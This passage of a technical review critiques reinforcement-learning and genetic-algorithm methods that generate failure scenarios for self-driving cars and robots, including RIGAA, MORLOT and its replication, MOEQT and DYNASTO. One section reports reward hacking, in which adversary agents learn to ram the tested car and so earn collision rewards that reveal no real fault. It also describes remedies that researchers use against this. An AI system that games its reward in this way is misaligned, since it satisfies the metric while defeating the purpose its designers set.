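Most of the benefit comes from using RL to generate the first 20% of the initial population. For mazes, raising this share from 0% to 20% increases fitness by 23.7 points, while raising it from 20% to 100% adds only 8. A GA needs only a few good parents because selection soon fills the population with their descendants. Diversity barely changes as the share rises, probably because the novelty objective and the removal of near-duplicates control it during the search.

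Humeniuk and colleagues conclude that RIGAA is robust to this setting, and chose 40% because a textbook recommends a balanced start. But a population built entirely by RL did about as well, so the random scenarios may not be needed. The results also don't show how few RL scenarios would be enough. If five worked as well as 30, a tester might be able to design them by hand and skip the training.

The experiments also do not compare RL with other ways of producing good starting scenarios. The GA can optimize the same surrogate directly, and from a random start it took about 45 minutes to produce road suites with an average fitness of 8.38. The agent's roads averaged 4.55 after seven hours of training. For mazes, the GA reached 182 in roughly an hour, while the agent averaged 87 after 14 hours. The GA's figures cover only the best 30 scenarios out of thousands, whereas the agent's cover everything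 it builds, but a tester who wants starting scenarios could use those 30.

The agent does have some advantages. Once trained, it builds a new road in about a tenth of a second, and its mazes are much more varied than the GA's, with a diversity of 0.94 against 0.76. Humeniuk and colleagues also argue that reusing solutions from earlier searches can keep a new search from exploring other regions. They did not test whether these advantages lead to more failures.

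The researchers also tried a different GA, SMS-EMOA, with the same RL-seeded first generation. It produced scenarios about 14% fitter, but diversity fell from 0.78 to 0.61 for mazes and from 0.81 to 0.62 for roads, so they kept NSGA-II. Changing the selection method affected diversity far more than changing the share of RL scenarios did.

### Results in the full simulators

In the main comparison, each method had at least ten runs of two hours each. The populations were smaller (40 for mazes and 50 for roads) because every scenario now had to be simulated.

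| Method | Maze fitness | Maze diversity | Road fitness | Road diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 3.23 | 0.982 | 0.31 | 0.953 |
| NSGA-II, random start | 6.95 | 0.924 | 0.81 | 0.806 |
| RIGAA | 8.19 | 0.919 | 0.91 | 0.749 |

In their introduction, Humeniuk and colleagues describe RIGAA's suites as more effective than NSGA-II's, by 20% for the robot and 12.26% for the car. "Effective" refers to average fitness, not the number of failures. The robot's figures in the table give a gain of about 18% rather than 20%.

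The robot's score is 1 divided by the share of waypoints it reaches, which also exaggerates some differences. A robot that reaches half of them scores 2, one that reaches a fifth scores 5, and one that reaches a tenth scores 10. A few mazes that stop the robot almost immediately can therefore raise the average of a whole suite.

The reported p-value of 0.004 also makes RIGAA's gain for the robot look more certain than it is. An effect this small could not produce so low a p-value with about ten runs per method, so the test must have treated individual scenarios as separate samples, even though scenarios from the same search are not independent. The differences in diversity were not statistically significant, but road diversity fell from 0.81 to 0.75, and ten runs could easily be too few to detect a real loss.

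A separate comparison on roads counted failures, again with two hours per run. RIGAA found 25.7 on average, AmbieGen 20.6, and Frenetic, another road generator that uses a GA, 14.0. According to the detailed results, RIGAA found 24.6% more than AmbieGen (the paper's introduction says 23.6%) and 83.2% more than Frenetic. The three tools' failures were about equally varied, measured by comparing the stretches of road where the car left its lane.

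AmbieGen ran the same search as RIGAA in this test but started from random roads, so the comparison isolates the effect of the RL start. It is the best evidence for RIGAA and shows a gain of about five failures per two-hour run. Training the agent took seven hours, in which AmbieGen could have found about 72 failures at its average rate. At these rates, RIGAA needs about 14 runs to make up for its training, although a tester can reuse the agent for as long as the surrogate remains a good guide.

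Humeniuk and colleagues also show mazes with mostly horizontal walls. The RL agent introduced this pattern, and the GA then made the mazes harder. One of them was the hardest maze in their experiments. Searches that started at random typically produced a mix of horizontal and vertical walls. Starting with the agent's mazes can therefore lead the search to a different kind of scenario, but a few examples do not show that the robot failed in a new way.

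### The 2023 road-testing competition

RIGAA had an outside test in 2023, when it entered a competition with five other road generators. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results. Each generator had three hours per run to test one of two driving programs in BeamNG.tech. BeamNG.AI, which Humeniuk and colleagues had used, knows the shape of the whole road in advance and drove at up to 70 kilometres per hour. DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, drove at up to 25 kilometres per hour. A test counted as a failure if more than 85% of the car left the lane with BeamNG.AI driving, or more than 10% with DAVE-2.

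The organizers ranked the generators by the variety of their failures. They described each failure by four features, measured from 30 metres before the car left the lane to 30 metres after:

- how many directions the road covers
- how sharp its tightest bend is
- how much the steering angle varies
- how close the car drives to the edge of the lane

They divided each feature into ten intervals, which gave a map of 10,000 cells. A run's score was the number of cells its failures filled, divided by the number that all the generators together filled on the same driving program. The final score was the sum of the average scores for the two programs.

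| Generator | Failures with BeamNG.AI | Failures with DAVE-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

RIGAA came second, with more than twice the score of the generator in third place. The winner, CRAG, worked through combinations of segment lengths and curvatures without using RL. It found 43% more failures than RIGAA on each driving program and scored 47% higher for coverage, so its lead in coverage may come mostly from finding more failures.

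This measure is stronger evidence of variety than Jaccard distance because two of its features describe how the car drove, it counts only failures, and RIGAA did not optimize for it. But a competition compares whole tools with different encodings and search methods, so RIGAA's second place does not show how much the RL start contributed.

### What has overtaken RIGAA

Humeniuk and Khomh, who developed RIGAA with one other researcher, entered the 2024 competition with AmbieGenVAE, a generator that doesn't use RL. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024 - Cyber-Physical Systems Track* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports that it came second of three, again behind CRAG. It scored slightly higher than CRAG for diversity on BeamNG.AI, but on DAVE-2 it found only 2.3 failures per run, compared with CRAG's 16.8. The third generator, OptAngle, found 167 failures per run on BeamNG.AI, more than three times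 as many as either of the others, but they were the least varied.

By 2026, the organizers had changed the task for self-driving cars. Entrants now had to order existing road tests to reveal failures early (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*). That year's results therefore do not rank road generators.

Humeniuk and Khomh (2025), in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, compared RIGAA directly with RILaST, which develops the approach they had entered in 2024. RILaST also learns from a cheap score before it uses the simulator, but it does so in a different way:

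1. A GA runs 50 times on a simple score, which for roads is the sharpness of the tightest bend. The final populations provide 10,000 varied, difficult roads.
2. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to encode its inputs as lists of numbers and then reconstruct them, trains on these roads.
3. A second GA searches among the encoded lists. The network turns each list back into a road, and the simulator tests it.

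RIGAA uses its score, which takes little compute, only to improve the starting population. Crossover and mutation can then readily produce easy roads again. RILaST's network was trained on difficult roads, so the offspring in every generation also tend to be difficult.

In two-hour runs on BeamNG.AI, RILaST found 3.68 times as many failures as RIGAA and 3.5 times as many as CRAG, with no significant difference in how varied the failures were. Preparing RILaST for roads took about an hour, compared with seven for RIGAA's agent. It can still produce invalid roads, so a quick check has to reject them before simulation.

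Another experiment separates the effect of the new encoding from that of the difficult examples. The search found 71% more failures than the best search on the original lists when the network trained on random roads, and 4.14 times as many as on the original lists when it trained on the difficult roads. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) cites RILaST as evidence that test generators depend on how they represent scenarios as well as on their search algorithm.

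The same study weakens the case for RIGAA's RL start. RIGAA found more failures than a plain GA, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.219). The plain GA described roads by their curvature at 17 points instead of by RIGAA's segments, so this comparison is less direct than the one with AmbieGen in 2023. AmbieGen, which now used a quickly computed score to choose which roads to simulate, found more failures on average than RIGAA, but this difference was not significant either.

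## City driving: one learned table for each safety rule

MORLOT (many-objective reinforcement learning for online testing) looks for different failures by trying to make a car break different rules. Ul Haq and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2022 and presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2023. They used the six requirements listed earlier, which cover lane keeping, three kinds of collision, arrival in time and traffic lights. While the car drives, an RL agent changes the weather and moves a pedestrian and a vehicle in front of the car.

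MORLOT searches for violations of all six requirements at once and drops a requirement from the search as soon as the car has violated it. A tester who instead split the budget evenly and searched for a violation of each requirement in turn would waste a sixth of it if the car never hit fixed objects, and the other shares might be too small to find the violations that are possible.

### An archive without a population

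This way of dividing the effort comes from MOSA, an evolutionary algorithm for testing ordinary software. A program can have many branches, the points where its code takes one path or another, and testers want at least one test for each. A test that comes close to every branch without reaching any is useless, so MOSA treats each branch as a separate objective. It keeps a list of the branches it has not yet reached and archives the best test for each branch it has reached. FITEST extends MOSA by shrinking the population as the list gets shorter, which saves test runs.

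MORLOT takes its archive and list of open objectives from many-objective search, but each objective is to make the car violate a requirement rather than to make a test reach a branch in the code. It uses RL instead of a genetic algorithm, so it has no population, crossover or mutation.

MORLOT replaces the evolutionary part with Q-learning. It keeps six Q-tables, one for each requirement, and each table estimates which action will bring the car closest to violating that requirement. The state is 19 numbers giving the positions, speeds and accelerations of the two cars, the pedestrian's movement, and the levels of rain, fog and light. Of the agent's 17 actions, one does nothing and each of the others makes one small change, such as raising the throttle of the vehicle in front by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or moving the sun by 2.5 degrees.

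At every step of a run, the program does the following:

1. It finds the open requirement with the highest reward after the last action, and takes the best action from that requirement's table, or occasionally a random one.
2. It performs the action and computes a separate reward for each requirement.
3. It updates all six tables, each with its own reward.
4. It adds the state and action to the record of the scenario. If the car has now violated a requirement, the program crosses that requirement off the list and archives the record, unless the archive already holds a shorter one for the same requirement.

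### Two requirements in competition

For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the vehicle in front is 10 metres from the tested car and the pedestrian is 20 metres away. The later steps in this table are invented, and the distances change faster than they would in a real run.

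| Step | Vehicle (m) | Pedestrian (m) | Rewards | Table followed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 and 0.05 | vehicle | vehicle reduces throttle |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 0.11 and 0.08 | vehicle | vehicle reduces throttle |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.11 and 0.13 | pedestrian | pedestrian speeds up |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.17 and 0.13 | vehicle | vehicle reduces throttle |

Suppose the tested car then hits the vehicle in front. The archive stores these four steps as the scenario for vehicle collisions. In the next run, the program ignores the vehicle's table when it chooses actions, even if the vehicle is 2 metres away and the pedestrian is 30 metres away. If a random action leads to another vehicle collision after three steps, the shorter scenario replaces the old one.

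The program keeps updating the vehicle's table even after it stops following that table. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that testers could reuse the tables on later versions of the driving software, but leave this to future work.

Switching between tables can distort the values they learn, because Q-learning scores each action as if the best actions for the same requirement will follow. At step 3, however, the pedestrian's table takes over, and the vehicle does not slow down any further on that step. The vehicle's table can therefore overestimate actions that help only if several more of the same kind follow.

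### The first results

Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives using a camera and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). TransFuser was then the highest-ranked publicly available system on the CARLA simulator's leaderboard. They tested it on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Every run started in sunny weather, with the vehicle 10 metres ahead and the pedestrian 20 metres away on a footpath. They also limited the adversaries' behaviour by hand, so that the pedestrian could not simply run into the car.

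The evaluation compared MORLOT with MOSA, FITEST and a random generator that used the same actions and kept an archive. Each method ran ten times on each road, for four hours per run, and the evaluation took more than 600 computing hours in total. The score was the share of the six requirements that the car violated at least once.

MORLOT scored significantly higher than every other method on every road. The study measured effect size as the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of another, counting ties as half. MORLOT's effect size was between 0.88 and 1.00 in all nine comparisons, and anything above 0.71 counts as large.

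The two evolutionary methods, MOSA and FITEST, did not beat random generation on any road. Their effect sizes against it were all below 0.5, and on the right turn MOSA was significantly worse, at 0.19. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space. Both methods have to choose every change in the environment before a run starts, so each candidate is a sequence as long as the longest possible run.

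They also had time for only about eight generations. Each simulation took about five minutes, so four hours allowed about 48, and the population was six, one for each requirement. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a genetic algorithm could do with a shorter encoding or a faster simulator.

### A setting that hid collisions

In a study presented at the same conference in 2025, Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code and doubled the runs to 20 for each method and road. They found that the comparison between MORLOT and random generation depended on a setting called "RL", which the documentation had not originally mentioned.

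The setting changes how the program detects violations. At each step, CARLA's sensors report collisions and lane departures, which the program writes to a file. With the setting on, the program reads the file after each step and then deletes it. This works for MORLOT, but the random generator reads the file only at the end of a run, when the earlier reports are gone. It then has to detect collisions from distances alone, and the code measures distances between the centres of objects. Two cars 4.5 metres long that touch bumper to bumper have centres 4.5 metres apart, so a rule that counts a collision only when the distance reaches zero will miss the crash.

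The setting should therefore be off for random generation, but it was on by default. Giamattei and colleagues ran the random generator with the setting on and with it off. The table shows the average number of violations per four-hour run.

| Road | MORLOT | Random, setting off | Random, setting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

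With the setting on, the program did not count the vehicle collisions that the random generator caused, so it recorded none on any road. With the setting off, it recorded an average of 1.50 on the straight road, 9.20 on the left turn and 0.45 on the right turn.

The share of requirements violated followed the same pattern. MORLOT and the correctly measured random generator each found violations of two to four of the six requirements, with no significant difference on any road. With the setting on, random generation never found violations of more than two. Twenty runs are enough to rule out an advantage for MORLOT close to the size of the original effect, but not a small one.

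The results for MORLOT and for random generation with the setting on matched those of the first study, which strongly suggests that the first study undercounted the random generator's collisions. Giamattei and colleagues did not retest MOSA or FITEST, but neither uses RL, so the same error may have lowered their scores too. MORLOT's lead over evolutionary search is therefore also in doubt.

The counts also illustrate the overcounting described earlier, in which one event violates two requirements. On the left turn, MORLOT recorded an average of 9.60 vehicle collisions and 5.85 lane violations, and Giamattei and colleagues observed that most vehicle collisions came with a lane violation.

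### Why the tables learned so little

A Q-table is useful only if the agent returns to states it has seen before. Giamattei and colleagues counted the rows in MORLOT's tables and found that the number grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. Nearly every step produced a new state, for which the table had no information about any of the 17 actions. The agent therefore chose almost blindly, even after its scheduled period of random exploration had ended.

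Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding the state to prevent this, with positions on a 10 by 10 grid and speeds to one decimal place. Giamattei and colleagues found that the code joins the 19 values into a string without this rounding. Even with rounding, the number of possible states would have been very large. Rain and fog have 41 levels each and light has 61, giving about 100,000 combinations. Multiplying by 100 grid cells for each car gives about a billion states, before counting speeds, accelerations or the pedestrian. Any one run visits only a small part of this space, and four hours of simulation could not cover much of it.

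The rule for choosing a table caused another problem. MORLOT follows the open requirement with the highest reward, but some rewards are usually higher than others, however likely a violation is. These are the averages that Giamattei and colleagues measured:

| Requirement | Average reward | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid other vehicles | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Avoid pedestrians | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| Avoid fixed objects | 6.8 | 5.3 |
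| Stay in lane | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Reach the destination | 0.8 | 0.9 |

On the straight road, MORLOT usually found a vehicle collision and a pedestrian collision first, then stopped searching for them. Fixed objects then had the highest reward, because the car always passes close to signs and traffic lights. MORLOT used the rest of its budget trying to cause a collision with one, but TransFuser never hit a fixed object in any of the 20 runs on any road, whichever generator was testing it. MORLOT was meant to prevent this kind of waste. An even split across the safety rules would have used only a sixth of the budget on fixed objects.

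The same rule left the traffic-light table with almost no influence. Its reward is zero until the car runs a red light, while the reward for fixed objects is always above zero, so the program has no basis for following the traffic-light table while fixed objects stay on the list. MORLOT averaged 1.25 traffic-light violations on the right turn, only slightly more than the 1.20 from random generation. Comparing each reward with its own usual level would make the choice between tables fairer, but it would not help tables in which the same state rarely recurs.

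### The reward as printed and as coded

The reward formula in the preprint by Ul Haq and colleagues would cause a different problem. For all requirements except traffic lights, it gives

reward = 1/d if d > 0, and 1,000,000 otherwise

where d is the distance between the tested car and "the object", scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This makes sense for collisions, since a smaller gap is more dangerous. But for the lane requirement the object is the centre of the lane, and for the destination requirement it is the destination. The formula would therefore reward the agent for making the car drive well. A car at 0.1 from the centre of its lane would earn 10, one at 0.9 would earn only 1.1, and one exactly in the centre would earn a million.

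According to Giamattei and colleagues, the code reverses the distance for these two requirements and uses 1/(1 − d). The reward is then 1.1 for a car at 0.1 from the centre and 10 for one at 0.9. Their measurements support this for the lane requirement. The median reward of 1.1 corresponds to a distance of about 0.09, which is plausible for a system that normally drives well. Under the printed formula, the same median would mean that the car spent half the time near the edge of its lane.

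Neither formula fits the destination reward. Dividing 1 by a number between 0 and 1 always gives at least 1, but the measured average was 0.8. The code may use the scaled distance itself, which starts at 1 and falls as the car advances. That would match Giamattei and colleagues' observation that this reward is highest at the start of the route and then declines. Their observation also rules out the printed formula, under which the reward would rise as the car approached its destination.

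So the printed formula is probably a mistake in the paper, and it does not explain why MORLOT did no better than random generation. The destination reward is still a poor guide because it falls as the car makes progress, almost regardless of what the agent does, so the agent cannot tell which of its actions delayed the car. The exception is when the vehicle in front stops and the tested car waits behind it.

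### A neural network with one requirement

Giamattei and colleagues then simplified the task to test whether RL could work in this setting at all. They dropped five of the requirements and kept only the one about collisions with the vehicle in front, which were possible on every road but not trivial to cause. They compared a DQN, which can generalise between similar states, with a single Q-table and random generation. A simulation now ended when the cars collided or when the tested car overtook the other one. Each method again had 20 four-hour runs on each road.

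The single Q-table did no better than random generation on any road. It had only one requirement and therefore no need to switch between tables, so the switching rule cannot have been the only problem.

The DQN caused about twice as many collisions as either alternative on the straight road and the right turn, and both differences were significant. On the straight road, it found its first collision about an hour sooner on average. It performed like random generation for the first 50 minutes, while it was still exploring, and did better after that. But on the left turn, it found significantly fewer collisions than the other two methods.

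The reward explains much of the failure on the left turn. At each step, the agent receives up to 100 for being close to the tested car and a million for a collision, but collisions are rare. The DQN learned to make the vehicle in front drop back towards the tested car. On the right turn this eventually led to collisions, but on the left turn the gap kept shrinking without any increase in collisions.

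Even a million points can be too weak an incentive when the collision is far in the future. MORLOT's discount factor is 0.9, so a collision 100 steps away is worth 1,000,000 × 0.9^100, or about 27. Collecting the average closeness reward of 12.1 at every step is worth 12.1/(1 − 0.9), or 121. Staying close is therefore worth more than a guaranteed collision more than about 86 steps away. The DQN may have used a different discount factor. But its small actions make long delays likely, because the agent has to repeat them many times before the vehicle's path changes noticeably.

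Small actions also help explain why random generation did well on the left turn. Only four of the 17 actions affect the vehicle's throttle or steering, and random choices among them tend to cancel out, so the vehicle mostly drives straight ahead. On this road, an obstacle happens to be straight ahead at the start of the bend. The vehicle hits it and stops with its tail in the lane, and TransFuser then drives into the vehicle.

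The recorded paths reveal more about diversity than the counts do. They show that the DQN doubled the number of failures mainly by repeating one effective tactic. On all three roads, the collisions happened when the vehicle in front stopped partly in the tested car's lane. Sometimes it had braked, but more often it had hit an obstacle. On the straight road and the right turn, the DQN learned to drive the vehicle into obstacles on the right. All the collisions on the right-turn route happened on the straight stretch before the bend, so the scenario did not test turning.

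Giamattei and colleagues recommend several changes for future agents:

- The reward could be the estimated probability of a collision, which takes speeds into account as well as distance.
- The state could give positions relative to the tested car, so that the agent can reuse what it learns in one place elsewhere on the road. GARL's policy does something similar by measuring positions from the landing marker.
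- The agent could hold each action for several simulator steps before choosing again.
- Actions could be whole manoeuvres, such as changing lane, with a separate controller to carry them out.

They did not test these changes. Their DQN shows that RL can find more failures than random generation on some roads, but it lacks MORLOT's central feature of searching for violations of several requirements at once.

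### Two violations in the same scenario

MORLOT searches for a separate scenario for each requirement, but requirements often affect one another. A car that brakes hard to avoid a collision may give its passengers a rough ride and arrive late. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Critical Scenario Generation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MOEQT, which searches for scenarios in which the car violates several requirements at once.

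MOEQT uses a single neural network instead of one table per requirement. The network receives the state and a weight for how much each requirement currently matters. For every action, it estimates a value for each requirement, and the agent compares the weighted sums. Suppose one action has values of 5 for closeness and 1 for discomfort, and another has 2 and 6. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the sums are 4.2 and 2.8, so the agent prefers the first action. With the weights reversed, the sums are 1.8 and 5.2, so it prefers the second. Training with many different weights lets the network handle different balances between the requirements.

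The original version of the paper concluded that MOEQT performed better overall than random generation and than an RL agent with a single combined reward. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues published a larger comparison with a more modest result. They tested Interfuser, another neural driving system, in CARLA. There were five requirements:

- to keep a safe distance
- to keep enough time before a possible collision
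- to complete the route
- to accelerate smoothly
- to match the speed of the surrounding traffic

Wu and colleagues combined these in pairs to make ten tasks, which they ran on six roads. The agent controlled two other vehicles and chose between manoeuvres such as lane changes and emergency braking, while CARLA's autopilot carried out the lane changes. For each task, the agents trained for 1,200 short episodes and then produced 100 test scenarios without further learning.

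The multi-objective agent made the car violate both requirements in 32% of scenarios, compared with 27% for the single-reward agent. The difference was statistically significant but small. The single-reward agent's violations were slightly more severe. The agents' collision rates, 45% and 44%, did not differ significantly.

Which agent did better depended on the pair of requirements. Interfuser hardly ever let the time to a possible collision fall below the one-second limit, so in the four pairs with this requirement, the agents could make progress only on the other one. The single-reward agent did better on these pairs. The multi-objective agent caused many more collisions in the two pairs that combined matching the traffic's speed with either smooth acceleration or completing the route. In both, the two measures were clearly correlated.

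The multi-objective agent's main advantage was diversity. Both agents produced similar numbers of distinct action sequences, but the multi-objective agent's sequences differed more from one another. The multi-objective agent led on every diversity measure on every road, with large effects for the Hamming distance between all action sequences and the DTW distance between the vehicles' movements. It created more varied traffic, but these measures do not show that Interfuser failed in more ways, because they covered all 100 scenarios in each task, including those without a violation.

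The definition of a violation was also broad. An average closest distance of less than 5 metres violated the safe-distance requirement, even if the car never touched anything. Wu and colleagues left random search out of the main experiments because both agents had significantly outperformed it in a pilot study. Given the MORLOT replication, a random baseline on all ten pairs and six roads would have been valuable.

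Engineers in industry also have doubts about MOEQT. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing self-driving cars, asked them about individual methods. They questioned MOEQT's choice of requirements and the realism of its scenarios, and were unsure whether it would be useful in practice. They were more positive about MARL-OT, which uses several RL agents to guide the surrounding vehicles into risky positions and then switches to rules that make them brake or change lanes. The engineers valued it because it tests how traffic and the self-driving car react to each other, and because it can produce ordinary traffic as well as dangerous situations.

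## When a crash counts as a fault of the tested car

An adversary that earns a reward for every collision can learn to ram the tested car. These crashes raise the generator's failure count but give developers nothing to fix. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking because the agent earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend.

Even a more varied set of failures can consist mostly of crashes that the tested car could not have prevented. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated a pedestrian crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. Their search moved the pedestrians and added noise to the cars' sensors. In all 25 failures it found, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. When they added a reward for trajectories unlike those of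 earlier failures, the search also found four cases in which the car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15 failures. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, warn that generators can also exploit loopholes in the simulator.

Testers try to separate valid failures from invalid ones. A failure is valid if the adversary behaved plausibly and left the tested car time to react. GARL does not check whether failures are valid, and the tests with a real drone checked only whether the causes were plausible.

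### Restricting, filtering and rewarding

One remedy is to restrict what the adversary can do, as MORLOT does with hand-written limits. *Adv-BMT* (2025) starts from a chosen collision, works backwards to the movements before it, and filters out unrealistic motion. *RCG* (2025) bases its adversaries on data from real crashes, which leads to more near-misses and glancing impacts. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) rewards collisions and near-misses but penalizes unrealistic driving and crossing solid lines.

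A test can be unfair even when the other cars move realistically. Real drivers sometimes cut in two metres ahead of another car and brake, and the car behind may be unable to avoid hitting them.

Another remedy is to sort the crashes after the run. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) sorts them by type of contact. The tested car is at fault if it drives into a vehicle ahead, but not if it is standing still. If another vehicle hits it from behind, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. These rules are easy to automate, but they count the tested car as at fault when an adversary cuts in too closely and brakes, because the contact looks like an ordinary rear-end collision.

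Sorting also can't recover the simulator time already spent on invalid crashes. The third remedy is to build the validity test into the reward. Corso and colleagues did this with responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of rules that defines safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes too small. They gave the search full credit only for crashes in which the car had broken the rules for long enough. In most of the crashes found in a test with one pedestrian, the car drove improperly in more than a quarter of the time steps. DYNASTO also builds validity into the reward, but it applies its rules to the adversary's driving instead of the tested car's.

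### DYNASTO's three rules

ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving, lists 24 critical highway situations, of which 21 involve two vehicles. Humeniuk and colleagues chose four in which the adversary makes the first move:

- It changes lane and cuts in ahead of the tested car.
- It changes lane while alongside the tested car.
- It brakes ahead of the tested car in the same lane.
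- It accelerates towards the tested car from behind.

They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities such as position and speed change over time. The symbol ◇ means "at some moment", so the first rule has the form

◇[0, T] (the adversary cuts in ∧ the gap is unsafe)

where T is the time of the collision and ∧ means "and". A crash is invalid if any of these statements is true:

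1. **Unsafe cut-in.** At some moment before the crash, the adversary cut in with too small a gap.
2. **Unsafe braking.** At some moment, the adversary braked ahead of the tested car in the same lane with too small a gap.
3. **Hit from behind.** At some moment, the adversary accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane.

All other collisions count as valid. A lane change from alongside is always invalid, because it leaves too little room at the side.

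The program measures the gap between the cars when the manoeuvre starts. If it used the gap just before impact, nearly every braking crash would be invalid, since the cars must come too close before they touch. So if an adversary brakes hard from a safe distance and the tested car doesn't respond, the crash is valid.

Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios that they had labelled by hand, but the rules as printed still give odd results in some cases. In ISO 34502, "acceleration" covers any vehicle that approaches from behind at a higher speed, but DYNASTO's third rule requires the adversary to be speeding up. If an adversary at a steady 29 metres per second hits the back of a tested car moving at 20 metres per second, it breaks none of the three rules, so the crash counts as valid. The rules also apply to the whole run, so if the adversary accelerates far behind the tested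 car and the two collide much later for another reason, the third rule still makes the crash invalid.

### How much room is enough

For two cars in the same lane, the safe distance is

d_safe = ½ (v_l² / a_l − v_f² / a_f) + v_f τ + d_min

Here v_l and v_f are the speeds of the leader and the follower, a_l and a_f are their strongest decelerations, τ is the follower's reaction time, and d_min is the minimum gap. DYNASTO sets both decelerations to −5 m/s², the reaction time to 0.2 seconds and the minimum gap to 5 metres. The first term is the difference between the two stopping distances, and the second is how far the follower travels before it brakes.

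If both cars drive at 25 metres per second, their stopping distances are equal and the first term is zero. The follower travels 5 metres during its reaction time, so with the 5-metre minimum it needs a gap of 10 metres. If the follower drives at 29 metres per second and the leader at 20, the first term is (841 − 400)/10 = 44.1 metres. Adding 5.8 metres for the reaction time and the 5-metre minimum gives 54.9 metres.

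These distances may leave less space between the cars than they seem to. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) adds a vehicle's length to the safe distance because it measures between fixed points on the two cars. DYNASTO's published formula also uses the distance between the cars' positions but adds no length. If those positions mark the cars' centres and each car is 5 metres long, the cars' length takes up the whole minimum gap.

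### What the adversary earns

The adversary's reward has two parts. At every step on which the current distance d_c is below the safe distance, it receives

R_coll = (d_safe − d_c) / d_safe

If the run ends in a collision, it also receives 30 points for a valid failure or a penalty for an invalid one:

R_invalid = −(d_safe − d_c) / 5

The penalty uses the distances at the start of the unsafe manoeuvre. In the second example, a cut-in at 20 metres falls 34.9 metres short, so the penalty for a crash that follows is 34.9/5, or about 7 points.

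The bonus is large enough to make a valid crash worth more to the adversary than staying close to the tested car. Suppose both cars drive at 25 metres per second with 5 metres between them. The adversary then earns 0.5 points per step. With DYNASTO's discount factor of 0.95, keeping that position forever would be worth 0.5/0.05 = 10 points. A valid crash is worth three times as much, while an invalid crash stops these rewards and adds a penalty. GARL's collision bonus is too small to have this effect.

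The penalty formula, as printed, may reward some invalid crashes. The third rule makes a hit from behind invalid at any distance. But if the adversary starts to accelerate 30 metres behind the tested car and the safe distance is 10 metres, the formula gives −(10 − 30)/5, a reward of 4 points. The code may handle this case separately.

Humeniuk and colleagues compared DYNASTO with an older RL adversary that earned a reward for every collision. The older adversary found fewer valid failures than a GA with fixed action sequences, even though only the adversary could react to the tested car. Being able to react therefore helps an agent little if its reward leads it to crashes that don't count as valid failures.

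### The choice of reaction time

The 0.2-second reaction time is poorly supported. Humeniuk and colleagues cite a market-research article that suggests about 0.1 seconds for automated driving. Corso and colleagues used zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay. Reimann and colleagues used 0.6 seconds, and UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping uses 0.75 seconds for its model of a careful human driver.

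The table puts these values into DYNASTO's formula and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Reaction time (s) | Both cars at 25 m/s | Follower at 29 m/s, leader at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 m | 49.1 m |
| 0.2 | 10.0 m | 54.9 m |
| 0.6 | 20.0 m | 66.5 m |
| 0.75 | 23.8 m | 70.9 m |

At equal speeds, a cut-in at 15 metres is safe with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and unsafe with 0.6. When the following car is much faster, safety depends more on the difference in stopping distances than on the reaction time.

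Assuming a shorter reaction time makes more crashes count as the tested car's fault, including some that a human driver could not avoid. That may be reasonable for software that reacts faster than people, but a regulator who compares the software with a careful human driver would not count some of these crashes. Failure counts from studies that assume different reaction times are therefore not comparable.

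### Would another driver have avoided the crash?

DYNASTO's formula allows for the leading car braking to a standstill, so it requires more distance than the tested car needs when the adversary cuts in and then keeps its speed. In the second example, the adversary cuts in 20 metres ahead at 20 metres per second while the tested car is driving at 29. Under DYNASTO's assumptions, the tested car closes 1.8 metres before it brakes and another 8.1 metres while it slows to 20 metres per second, so it needs only 9.9 of the 20 metres. If it fails to brake and crashes, the crash is largely its own fault, but DYNASTO discards it because the formula classifies the cut-in as unsafe.

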